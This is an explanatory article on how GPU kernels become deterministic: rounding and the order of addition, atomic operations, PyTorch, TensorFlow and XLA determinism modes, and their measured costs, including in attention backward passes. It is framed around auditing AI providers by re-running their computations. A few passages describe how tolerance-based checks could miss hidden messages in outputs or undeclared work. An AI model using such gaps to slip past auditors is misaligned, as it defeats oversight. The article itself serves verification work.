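# Deterministic GPU kernels and what they cost when a computation must be re-run and checked

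## What must happen for a re-run on a GPU to give the same bits?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does thousands of arithmetic operations at once, and companies use GPUs to train and run nearly all large AI models. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A deterministic kernel returns exactly the same bits whenever it gets the same inputs. Other kernels return results that differ slightly from run to run, usually in the last digits. Most users never notice these differences, but they matter to anyone who wants to check a computation by re-running it.

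This kind of check is called re-execution. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) writes a provider's report that model f, given prompt x, produced answer y as the claim f(x) = y. An auditor can test the claim by running f on x again and comparing the result with y. Cankaya considers inspectors who monitor an AI agreement between rival states, where a provider would cheat whenever detection looked unlikely. A customer could use the same test to check whether the model they paid for is the one that answered.

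The two sides can compare hashes instead of full results. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a very different string. A provider can publish the hash immediately and keep the data private, but cannot alter the data later without being detected. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built this way. The operator signs and publishes hashes of each request and its output. Anyone who doubts an output can demand a second run on the same GPU architecture with the same drivers, and the verdict depends on whether the two outputs match byte for byte.

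Training takes more work to check, because repeating a whole training run takes as much computation as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposes that the auditor re-run only chosen segments, each starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) considers two trainers who disagree about the result of the same training program. A referee compares their lists of checkpoint hashes and finds the first mismatch. The trainers then re-run that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until one training step remains. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) publishes hashes for every step of the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, so that an outsider can replay any one step and check it.

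Comparing hashes works only if an honest re-run matches exactly, because a mismatch looks the same whether the provider swapped the model or one weight in a billion differed in its last bit. Some auditing schemes avoid this problem by comparing the numbers themselves and accepting small differences. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), for example, the verifier re-runs short training segments and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones, with a tolerance calibrated on the verifier's own re-runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Such methods work on ordinary software that doesn't give the same bits on every run, but anything that stays within the tolerance passes. Cankaya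 worries that this could include messages hidden in the outputs, unreported changes to the software and undeclared extra work.

For the hashes to agree, the second run needs the same inputs, including the weights and, in training, the same data in the same order. It must also use the same random numbers and perform the same roundings in the same sequence. Careful records make it possible to reproduce the inputs, and recorded seeds do the same for much of the randomness. The sequence of roundings is harder to reproduce because it depends on how the GPU divides the work.

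### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. With three significant decimal digits, 3450 becomes 3.45 × 10³ and 0.486 becomes 4.86 × 10⁻¹. The format covers an enormous range, but almost every operation must round its result to the nearest number the format can hold.

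Take the numbers 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and keep three significant digits throughout. Adding from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds back to 100. The next 0.4 disappears in the same way, and so does the last. Adding in two pairs goes differently, because the second pair makes 0.8 before it meets the large number, and 100.8 rounds up:

- ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100
- (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

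The exact sum is 101.2, so adding in pairs happens to come closer here. Accuracy doesn't matter to an auditor who is checking whether the bits match. Both procedures are legitimate ways to add four numbers, but they give different bits because floating-point addition is not associative: (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of each addition for a given format and rounding rule, on any processor that follows it. In a 2011 white paper, NVIDIA adds four numbers in two ways, one after another and in pairs. Each way gives the same result on every compliant system, but the two results may differ from each other. So a re-run that does these additions in the same order gives the same bits.

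The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, demonstrates this with eight numbers, four between 0.0000000001 and 1 and the other four their negatives. Their true sum is zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results. A large matrix multiplication contains millions of sums, many with thousands of terms each.

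### How a GPU divides a sum

Starting a kernel starts many threads, often millions, each running the kernel's code on its own part of the data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of its guide for GPU programmers, explains that threads form blocks and that each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor (SM). An SM is a processing unit, and a large GPU has roughly a hundred of them. The A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, has 108 active SMs, and its successor, the H100, has 132.

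A matrix multiplication kernel usually divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one block of threads. Each number in a tile is the sum of many products, and combining many numbers into one like this is called a reduction. If one SM does the whole reduction for its tile, the program fixes the order of addition. But there may be fewer tiles than SMs. Cutting a 1,024 by 1,024 output into 128 by 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, which would leave more than half of an H100's SMs idle. To use more SMs, the kernel can split each reduction so that several SMs each add up some of the products and a further step combines their partial sums.

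Chance can enter at that further step. NVIDIA gives no guarantee about the order in which blocks reach the SMs, and requires programmers to write kernels whose blocks can run in any order. The simplest way to combine the partial sums is atomic addition, a hardware instruction that lets many SMs add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive, without losing any contribution. For threads in the same group of 32 that update one cell, NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* guarantees that every update happens, one at a time, but leaves their order undefined. Between SMs, the order depends on which one finishes first, and Cankaya lists memory delays, cache contents, clock frequency and slowdowns from heat as things that can change that from one run to the next.

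Suppose four SMs hold the partial sums 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and add them atomically to a cell that starts at zero, with each result rounded to three significant digits. If the 100 arrives first or second, the cell ends at 100. If it arrives third or last, the small numbers already in the cell sum to at least 0.8, and the cell ends at 101. The program, inputs and machine are the same in every case. If all arrival orders were equally likely, half the runs would give 100 and half would give 101.

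A kernel can avoid this and still work in parallel. Each SM writes its partial sum to its own cell, and a second step adds the cells in a fixed order, regardless of which SM finished first. The standard reduction in CUB, NVIDIA's library of GPU algorithms, works this way by default. Threads combine their numbers in a fixed tree, first within small groups and then within blocks, and a second kernel adds the blocks' results.

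There is fairly direct evidence that atomic addition, not parallelism itself, makes results vary. Cankaya ran unmodified language-model software repeatedly on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU, comparing runs with the same GPU model, software and batch size. The results were identical to the last bit except for some models with weights compressed to integers. Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with one kernel for unpacking its compressed weights but varying results with another, whose source code contains atomic additions. The tests did not cover training, where atomic addition is more common.

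### Requests, batches and the two phases of generation

Most servers combine many users' requests into a batch, and each kernel processes the whole batch at once, which keeps the GPU busy. To answer a request, a language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces one token at a time (decode). Each new token depends on all earlier ones, so the server stores certain intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values, in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The attention kernels read this cache for each new token.

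The two phases give the kernels inputs of very different shapes. A prefill may bring in thousands of tokens from one request, while a decode step brings in one from each active request. New requests also join and finished ones leave between steps, so the batch size can change from one token to the next. This is the main reason the same prompt gets different answers.

### Four properties

"Deterministic" can therefore mean several things, depending on what may change between the first run and the second. The table lists four properties, all of which require the auditor to have the same weights, inputs and random seeds.

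| Property | What may change while the bits stay the same | What the auditor must still match |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | The timing of the run and the order in which SMs finish | Batch size, place in the batch, GPU model, software versions |
| Position invariance | The request's place in the batch | Batch size, GPU model, software versions |
| Batch invariance | The batch size, the place in the batch and the other requests | GPU model, software versions |
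| Cross-platform reproducibility | GPU model and library versions | Batch size and place in the batch, unless the kernels are batch-invariant too |

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a kernel can have the first property but lack batch invariance. Its example kernel sums rows of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], on two SMs. When the batch has only one row, the kernel splits it so that both SMs have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch has four rows, both SMs have enough work without splitting, and the kernel adds each row from left to right. For the row [100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4], the kernel returns 101 every time the row is processed alone and 100 every time it is in a batch of four.

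The same paper gives formal definitions of the two invariances. Write $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for a batch of $n$ requests, and $F_n(X)_i$ for the output that the kernel returns for request $i$. The kernel is batch-invariant if

$$x_i = x'_j \implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j.$$

In words, if the same request appears in two batches of any size, at any two places, it gets the same output in both. The kernel is position-invariant if, for every permutation matrix $P$ (a matrix that only reorders the rows),

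$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X).$$

Reordering the batch then reorders the outputs without changing their values. Both definitions treat the output as a function of the batch, so they assume run-to-run determinism. A kernel whose atomic additions run in a different order each time has no single value of $F_n(X)$.

Batch invariance implies position invariance. Let $X' = PX$, and suppose the reordering moves request $i$ to place $j$, so that $x'_j = x_i$. The first definition, with $m = n$, gives $F_n(PX)_j = F_n(X)_i$, so the request that moved to place $j$ gets the same output as before. This holds for every place $j$, as the second definition requires.

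The reverse is not true, and the four-number kernel is a counterexample. In a batch of four, it adds every row from left to right, so a row gives the same result in any of the four positions. The kernel is therefore position-invariant at that size, as it is in a batch of one, where there is only one position. But its result still depends on batch size, since it returns 101 in the small batch and 100 in the large one.

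The second definition is slightly weaker than an auditor would like. A kernel that divided every row by the largest number in the batch would satisfy it, because reordering the rows doesn't change that number, but each output would depend on the other requests. To ignore the *contents* of those requests, the auditor must also know that the kernel computes each row from that row's own data. The usual kernels for running language models appear to do this. Cankaya varied the requests batched with a test prompt and found that their tokens never affected the prompt's result.

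With position-invariant kernels, an auditor who knows the batch size can put the request in any slot, fill the other slots with dummy requests, and expect the same bits. This works for much ordinary software. In the software Zhao and colleagues examined, the standard kernels for matrix multiplication, averages and two common normalising steps were position-invariant without being batch-invariant. One exception is stream-k, a scheduling method for matrix multiplication that splits the sums differently for different output tiles. Thinking Machines points out that a request's result can then also depend on its slot.

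With batch-invariant kernels, an auditor can re-run a single request alone and needs no record of how busy the server was. But as Cankaya notes, if the batch size does not affect the output, the auditor cannot use the output to check the batch size that the provider reported. An inspector looking for undeclared work on the same machine might therefore prefer kernels that are *not* batch-invariant.

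Neither invariance carries over to other hardware. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove for their system explicitly excludes other hardware, kernel versions and number formats. A kernel may well add numbers in a different order on each GPU model, even if the order is fixed on any one model. In CUB, NVIDIA offers separate settings for agreement between runs and agreement between GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for agreement across hardware and warn that people often confuse it with determinism on one machine, which is all that the deterministic modes of most machine-learning frameworks provide.

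## What do deterministic modes in machine-learning frameworks change, and what do they cost?

Most people who train models don't write their own kernels. They build a model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which picks a kernel for each operation, often from NVIDIA's libraries. Results can then vary for two reasons, which OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler, treats separately. First, the software may not pick the same kernel every time. Many frameworks autotune, meaning they time several kernels for the same operation and keep the fastest. The candidates may differ by microseconds, so a warmer chip or a busy operating system can change which one is fastest, and a different kernel will often add the numbers in a different order. Second, the chosen kernel may contain atomic additions, which make results vary even when the program is identical.

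Both matter to an auditor, because a re-run restarts the program. A program that autotunes once and keeps its choices may produce identical results until someone restarts it. Deterministic modes therefore restrict the choice of kernels and replace those that use atomics.

### PyTorch and the libraries beneath it

PyTorch's main switch for determinism is `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page defines deterministic algorithms as those that, for a given input and "when run on the same software and hardware, always produce the same output". This definition covers run-to-run determinism, but not determinism across releases or platforms.

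With deterministic mode on, PyTorch uses a deterministic version of an operation if it has one and otherwise stops with an error. It has deterministic versions of convolutions and of most operations that add values at positions given by a list of indices. It has none for running totals of floating-point numbers, weighted histograms or a standard loss function for classification.

More than half of the operations that raise an error do so only in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients. Enlarging an image shows why. In the forward pass, each new pixel is a blend of a few old ones, and one thread can compute it alone. In the backward pass, each old pixel collects contributions from all the new pixels it influenced, so multiple threads add to the same cell. Running a finished model needs no backward pass, which helps explain why Cankaya got bit-identical answers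 from language models without setting any determinism flags.

A user can set `warn_only=True` to replace deterministic mode's errors with warnings. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the fast attention kernels then print one warning and still use their nondeterministic backward pass, even where a deterministic one exists. TAO, an NVIDIA toolkit for training vision models, uses this setting, and according to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, full reproducibility isn't guaranteed for every model. An auditor therefore needs to know whether `warn_only` was set, as well as whether deterministic mode was on.

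The lists of affected operations are not fully reliable either. PyTorch's reproducibility note uses `index_add`, a sum by index, as its example of an operation that raises an error, but the page for the switch lists it as having a deterministic version. The note is probably out of date, because Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues timed a deterministic `index_add` in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024). They also ran the operations that PyTorch documents as nondeterministic 10,000 times on an H100, with many input shapes, and only nine varied. When they asked for a deterministic `scatter_reduce`, another sum by index, they got an unexpected error.

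For convolutions, PyTorch calls cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels. With `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark` on, cuDNN times several algorithms whenever it meets a new input size and uses the fastest for the rest of the process. Turning this off makes the choice repeatable, but the chosen algorithm may still use atomics. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` rules out those algorithms, as does PyTorch's main switch. *Odds and Ends*, a page of NVIDIA's cuDNN documentation, says that most routines in a given version return the same bits on GPUs with the same architecture (generation of chip design). The exceptions all use atomics, and most of them compute gradients.

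Frameworks send matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, whose results are repeatable by default. According to NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), routines from one version of the toolkit produce "the same bit-wise results at every run" on GPUs with the same architecture and number of SMs. This includes split-K kernels, which divide one long sum among several SMs, because cuBLAS adds the parts in a fixed order. A few matrix-vector routines have a much faster version that uses atomics, but users must enable it.

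The promise does not hold when a program uses several streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run concurrently. cuBLAS kernels need scratch memory (workspace), and with several streams active the library may choose different kernels depending on the workspace it assigns. Setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` prevents this. The value `:4096:8` takes about 24 MiB of extra GPU memory, and `:16:8` may reduce speed. An older version of PyTorch's note included an instruction to set this variable. The May 2026 version omits it, although NVIDIA's documentation from the same month still recommends it.

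PyTorch can also compile a model with its compiler, Inductor, which generates and autotunes new kernels. The main switch puts Inductor into a deterministic mode, where it uses fixed rules instead of timings to decide how to divide a reduction. The developer drisspg (2025) found that, without this mode, compiled attention kernels gave repeatable results in the forward pass but not in the backward pass.

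### TensorFlow and XLA

TensorFlow has one switch for the whole framework, `enable_op_determinism()`. TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism* states that an operation run repeatedly with the same inputs on the same hardware "will have the exact same outputs each time". The user must also set the random seeds and keep the software environment fixed. As in PyTorch, operations without a deterministic version raise an error, though TensorFlow's developers warn that bugs may let some run without one.

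The switch also covers the preparation of training data, which it can slow far more than any kernel. Programs often distort training images at random, using many processor threads in parallel. If the threads share one random number generator, their timing determines which image gets which random number. TensorFlow therefore runs such steps one at a time, which can make them "several orders of magnitude slower". Programmers can avoid the slowdown with stateless random operations, which compute each random number from a seed supplied with the call. A user who timed only the whole training run might well blame the GPU kernels for this slowdown, although they don't cause it.

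XLA compiles models written in the TensorFlow and JAX frameworks. Its flag `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` removes nondeterministic kernels from the candidates and rewrites some operations that would otherwise need atomics. Compilation fails if an operation has no deterministic implementation. Sergachev's *Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops* introduced the flag as a narrower alternative to an older one, so that XLA could still autotune among the deterministic kernels. However, OpenXLA's current documentation lists disabling live autotuning as one of the flag's effects.

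Switching autotuning off usually results in a slower kernel. XLA users can avoid this by autotuning once, saving the choices and making later compilations load them, as OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* explains. Another flag makes compilation fail if a saved choice is missing. This suits re-execution because a provider could keep the tuned speed and give the auditor the saved choices along with the model.

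AMD's GPUs need similar restrictions. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists seven settings for its training software and what users give up with each, such as atomics in matrix multiplication, autotuned kernels or compilation. Like most of the other documentation, it describes these tradeoffs but doesn't measure them.

### Ways to fix the order of a sum

NVIDIA's slide deck *Determinism in Deep Learning* notes that atomic addition is very easy to program, needs no coordination between thread blocks and does not stall the other threads. Each deterministic replacement lacks at least one of these advantages.

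For a single long sum, the usual replacement is a two-stage sum like CUB's. In the first stage, each block of threads adds its numbers in a fixed tree. If a block has 1,024 numbers, thread *i* first adds number *i* + 512 to number *i*, which leaves 512 sums. The next step leaves 256, and after ten steps there is one. The second stage then adds the blocks' results.

The second stage must not start until every block has finished, and GPUs lack a simple barrier at which all the blocks of a kernel wait for each other. One solution is to launch a second kernel, which begins only when the first is done. Another is to use a counter that each block increments as it finishes, so that the block that brings the counter to its final value adds up all the cells. The increments are atomic and come in varying order, but this affects only which block does the final addition. Both solutions need one cell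 of memory per block, plus time for the second launch or for the last block's addition.

Blocks can also take turns adding to one shared cell. A semaphore, which is a counter in memory, holds the number of the block whose turn it is. Block 0 adds its partial sum and raises the counter to 1, which lets block 1 add its own. Because the order is fixed, adding the partial sums 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and rounding to three digits after each addition gives 100 every time. This takes almost no extra memory, but blocks that finish early must wait, and their SMs may be idle. Suppose eight blocks each compute for 10 microseconds and then need 1 microsecond to add a tile of results to the same output. If they all finish computing together, the last one is done after 18 microseconds. With atomics, different blocks could add to different cells of the tile at once, and the job might take little more than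 11 microseconds.

Careless use of a semaphore can make the program hang. Because blocks may start in any order, waiting blocks could occupy every SM and keep the block whose turn it is from starting. Programmers can prevent this by numbering blocks in the order they start and giving each block the work that belongs to its number.

No block has to wait if each writes its results to a separate buffer. NVIDIA's slides show this method for the gradients of a convolution, where every block writes partial gradients and a later reduction combines them in a fixed order. It resembles the two-stage sum, except that each block stores a whole array instead of one number. The gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 64 MiB in 32-bit numbers, so splitting the work eight ways takes 512 MiB, which the GPU must write and then read again. A kernel can avoid both the waiting and the extra memory by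 not splitting the reduction, as one of PyTorch's attention kernels does in deterministic mode, but then fewer SMs have work.

Sums by index need a different approach because the numbers that belong together aren't known in advance. A language model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In training, each token in the text adds a gradient to its row, an operation called a scatter-add, and a common word may add thousands to the same row. To fix the order, the program sorts the contributions by row number, keeping those for the same row in their original order, then adds up each group from start to finish. The sort requires extra passes over the indices and memory for the sorted copy. A very common word also creates one long group, which may keep a single SM busy after the others have finished. OpenXLA warns that sorting in place of atomics can cause "substantial runtime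 throughput loss".

### NVIDIA's three levels for sums

NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries (CCCL), which include CUB, offer three levels of determinism for a sum. The level `not_guaranteed` allows atomics, so one kernel can do the whole reduction. NVIDIA describes it as the fastest, particularly for small inputs, where launching a second kernel takes a noticeable share of the time. The default, `run_to_run`, uses the fixed tree with a second kernel, and NVIDIA calls it "slightly slower". According to NVIDIA's *cub::DeviceReduce*, CUB uses the default method even when `not_guaranteed` is requested if the output has a different number format from the running total.

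A fixed tree can still give different results on two GPU models, because CUB may divide the input into tiles of different sizes. The third level, `gpu_to_gpu`, makes the order of additions irrelevant. It groups the values by size into bins, three by default, and keeps a separate total for each. For example, if the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, one bin would hold the 100 and another the three small numbers. The small numbers add up to exactly 1.2 in any order, and the program adds 100 and 1.2 and rounds to 101 only at the end. The real method works on binary digits and can divide a number between bins, but additions within a bin still need no rounding, so their order cannot change the total.

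On an H200 GPU, `gpu_to_gpu` takes 20% to 30% more time for large inputs, which reduces throughput by 17% to 23%. NVIDIA doesn't specify which of the other two levels it used for comparison, but they take similar amounts of time for large inputs. Using more bins would improve accuracy but take longer. Even with three bins, NVIDIA reports a tighter error bound than for ordinary pairwise summation, so the slower method also provides some extra accuracy.

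NVIDIA's *Top-K* has since extended the levels beyond sums to selecting the *k* largest items in a list. Results can vary there even without rounding, because several items may tie for the last place.

### Measured costs

The broadest comparison of whole networks, *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2021), is now old. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks with TensorFlow's deterministic and default settings, for 100 steps each, on three NVIDIA GPUs. They measured the time spent in GPU kernels, which excludes data preparation. They also varied the filter size in a small six-layer network. They report times relative to the default, so their most striking figure, 746%, means 7.46 times the default time, not an increase of 746%.

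Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed smaller workloads. For 100 sums of about 4.2 million numbers each, they compared a deterministic tree with a method that uses the same tree inside each block but combines the blocks' results atomically. They also timed `index_add` on a 1,000 by 1,000 input, and trained a small graph neural network on a dataset of 2,708 linked scientific papers. The network's only nondeterministic operation was `index_add`, yet 1,000 nondeterministic training runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

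*EigenAI* has newer figures for running models, not training them. Alves and colleagues compared their own deterministic matrix-multiplication kernels with cuBLAS on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. The table converts all these results to throughput loss.

| What ran | GPU | Time relative to the faster, less strict version | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sum, tree instead of atomics | V100 | 1.002 | 0.2% | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
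| Long sum, tree instead of atomics | GH200 | 1.078 | 7% | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| `index_add` | H100 | 12.6 | 92% | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| Training a small graph network | not named | 2.7 | 63% | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| Training MobileNet | V100 | 1.01 | 1% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Training VGG-19 | V100 | 1.85 | 46% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Six-layer network, 7×7 filters | P100 | 7.46 | 87% | Zhuang and colleagues |
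| Six-layer network, 7×7 filters | V100 | 2.41 | 59% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Six-layer network, 7×7 filters | T4 | 1.96 | 49% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Matrix multiplication, compressed weights | Hopper | 1.01–1.03 | 1–3% | Alves and colleagues |

Alves and colleagues' kernels lost about 5% of throughput on multiplications with mixed number formats, and a complete run of the language model took about 1.8% longer. In *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, Warden (2022) cites a much larger slowdown from a guide to repeatable training, in which one run went from 28 to 105 minutes, a 73% loss of speed. This is weak evidence about kernels because it is a single secondhand case and the guide's changes may have slowed other parts of the program too.

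A recent equivalent of the ten-network comparison is hard to find. Newer studies of training tend to concentrate on attention, where *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic backward pass reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. The old percentages for image networks are a poor guide to how much a language model would slow down today, because the networks, libraries and GPUs have all changed.

### Why the penalty varies so much

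Much of the difference between operations comes from how many additions must be reordered. In the long sum of more than four million numbers on the V100, the atomic method already used a fixed tree inside each of 128 blocks, so determinism changed only how the program combined the 128 partial results. In `index_add`, almost any addition may collide with another, so the deterministic version must organise all of them. Atomics are not always fast. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues made every thread add its number atomically to one cell, the V100 took 872 milliseconds instead of about 6.5, because the additions had to happen one at a time. On an AMD MI250X, the fastest method they tried was deterministic.

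Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic mode relied on a narrower set of kernels for convolutions, and they attribute the slowdown to that. The mode adds no time when the fastest kernel for a given filter size is deterministic; otherwise, the slowdown depends on how much slower the fastest deterministic kernel is. This would explain why running time on the V100 rose steadily with filter size, from 1.29 times the default for 1×1 filters to 2.41 times for 7×7. Using four times as many channels, the separate slices of data that a convolution processes, raised the ratio from 1.32 to 1.54. Changing the batch size or the number of layers made little difference.

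The two studies found different trends on newer GPUs, but their results are compatible because they have different causes. Zhuang and colleagues found consistently higher overhead on the P100, the oldest of their three GPUs, than on the V100 and T4. A library can gain better deterministic convolution kernels for newer chips, which lowers the penalty. For the long sum, Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured a larger penalty on the GH200 than on the much older V100. A faster chip finishes the parallel part of a sum sooner, so the final step takes a larger share of the time. The GH200 needed less than half the V100's time for the whole job, and its fastest settings used 512 blocks instead of 128, which left more partial results to combine at the end. The V100's penalty of 0.2% is in any case barely larger than the variation between its timings.

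Different hardware can avoid the slowdown. Groq's LPU, a chip whose compiler fixes the timing of every operation in advance, ran a deterministic `index_add` in 12.0 microseconds. The H100 took 12.8 microseconds with atomics and 161 without them. Some of the researchers worked for a Groq company, and the comparison covers only a few operations. Still, it suggests that most of the 92% loss of speed comes from imposing an order on a GPU's unpredictable threads, and that a fixed order need not be slow.

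## How much does a fixed order of addition slow down training?

Most of the kernels that train a large language model can add in a fixed order with little loss of speed. According to *DASH*, training batches are usually large enough for matrix multiplications to keep every SM busy without split-K. The forward pass of attention and the normalising steps typically finish each sum inside one block of threads. The exception is the backward pass of attention, which accounts for the 37.9% loss of throughput that *DASH* reports.

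### Why the backward pass of attention is the hard case

Attention lets each token draw information from other tokens. For every token $i$, the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The dot product of query $i$ and key $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, is a score for how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average $\sum_j p_{ij} v_j$. A model runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

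The backward pass starts from the gradients of the outputs, $dO_i$, and works back to the gradients of the scores, $dS_{ij}$. From these it computes a gradient for every query, key and value:

$$dQ_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_j dS_{ij}\,k_j, \qquad dK_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i dS_{ij}\,q_i, \qquad dV_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,dO_i.$$

The attention computation can be viewed as a table with one row per query and one column per key. The query gradient dQ is summed along each row, while dK and dV are summed down each column. An SM that processes whole columns can finish their dK and dV by itself and keep the running totals in its fastest memory, but each row is then split across many SMs, which must combine their contributions to dQ. If each SM processed whole rows instead, the SMs would have to combine two gradients rather than one, so FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, divides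 the work by columns.

A kernel could avoid adding across SMs by going through the table twice, once by columns and once by rows. But the second pass would have to compute much of the table again, because FlashAttention recomputes it piece by piece instead of storing it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the table has 268 million entries per head, and storing them would take too much memory. In *TurboPairFormer*, Ran, Lowman and colleagues (2026) tried a two-pass version of their kernel for protein-structure models. Its backward pass took 28% to 64% longer, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

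### Taking turns on a small grid

Suppose a kernel cuts the table into three rows and three columns of tiles and gives one column each to SMs A, B and C. Each SM works down its column, taking 3 microseconds to compute a tile and 1 microsecond to add the tile's contribution to that row's part of dQ.

With atomics, all three SMs finish their first tile at about the same time, and their contributions *a*, *b* and *c* can arrive in any of six orders. Swapping the first two arrivals doesn't change the sum, because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same number. Each number in dQ therefore has three possible values, (*a* + *b*) + *c*, (*a* + *c*) + *b* and (*b* + *c*) + *a*. When *DASH* repeated the same backward pass ten times with atomics, the largest differences between gradients averaged 0.00024 to 0.00049, depending on the mask.

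The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, the version for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, uses a semaphore to make the SMs take turns. If A always goes before B and B before C, the timetable in microseconds is:

| | SM A | SM B | SM C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | computes 0–3, adds 3–4 | computes 0–3, waits, adds 4–5 | computes 0–3, waits, adds 5–6 |
| Row 2 | computes 4–7, adds 7–8 | computes 5–8, adds 8–9 | computes 6–9, adds 9–10 |
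| Row 3 | computes 8–11, adds 11–12 | computes 9–12, adds 12–13 | computes 10–13, adds 13–14 |

The work takes 14 microseconds instead of 12. B and C wait only once, because the delay in the first row staggers them for the rest of the job. When a kernel processes many heads one after another, this start-up delay is a small part of the total time.

Language models usually apply a causal mask, which prevents a token from drawing on later tokens. This leaves nearly half of the table empty. In the small grid, A keeps three tiles, B has two (rows 2 and 3) and C has one (row 3). C computes its tile in 3 microseconds but must wait for A and B to work down to row 3, so it doesn't add its contribution until microsecond 13. The job still takes 14 microseconds, though it has only six tiles and would take 8 if the work were divided evenly.

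### Changing the schedule

The *DASH* paper, published in January 2026 by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model has *n* SMs and *n* columns, a computing time *c* and an adding time *r* for each tile, and *m* heads. With a causal mask, FlashAttention-3's order takes about

$$m\,n\,(c+r) + (n-1)\,r,$$

whereas the best possible schedule takes

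$$\frac{m\,(n+1)\,(c+r)}{2}.$$

For two heads on the small grid, that is 26 microseconds against 16. With many SMs, the ratio approaches two.

The simplest remedy is to go through the rows from bottom to top. On the small grid, all three SMs then begin with row 3, the only row C contributes to. C finishes after 6 microseconds instead of 14 and can start on a long column of the next head. Two heads take 18 microseconds, close to the optimum.

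For attention without a mask, which is common in image models, DASH starts each SM on a different row. A takes rows 1, 2, 3, B takes 2, 3, 1 and C takes 3, 1, 2. No two SMs add to the same row at once, so none has to wait and the job takes 12 microseconds. The order of addition is still fixed, but it differs between rows. Row 1 always receives results from A, then C, then B, while row 2 receives them from B, then A, then C. DASH extends this to causal masks by pairing the longest column with the shortest, the second longest with the second shortest, and so on, which gives every SM equal work.

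On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, the new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's. This is well short of the factor of two, partly because the model assumes that signals between SMs take no time. On the H800 they take from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. With unmasked texts of 16,384 tokens, up to 128 SMs must signal one another, and the theoretically optimal schedule was slightly slower than the original. With causal masks, the theoretically optimal schedule also needs about ten more registers (small, fast stores) per thread. At a head size of $d = 128$, the kernel ran out of registers and had to use slower memory, so the simple bottom-to-top schedule was faster.

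Better scheduling reduces the slowdown but doesn't remove it. If the largest speed-up applied to the case with the largest loss, the deterministic kernel would run at 0.621 × 1.28 = 0.79 times the speed of the one that uses atomics, or about 21% slower.

FlashAttention-4, designed for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, also makes SMs take turns but arranges the work to shorten the waits. The developers' post, *FlashAttention-4*, reports deterministic throughput of up to about 85–90% of normal. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) cites a loss of up to 25% for the same software.

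Achanta also timed both versions on an H100, where the deterministic mode took 24% longer than the normal mode in FlashAttention-3 and 19% longer in FlashAttention-4. The slowdown varied widely by workload, from 9% to 44% across eleven listed shapes in FlashAttention-3. It was smallest for two 8,192-token texts with 64 query heads and largest for a single text of that length with eight heads. More heads may help because the SMs can spread out over them, so fewer need to add to the same rows at once. The 37.9% throughput loss, which corresponds to 61% more time, is therefore better treated as a bad case than a typical one.

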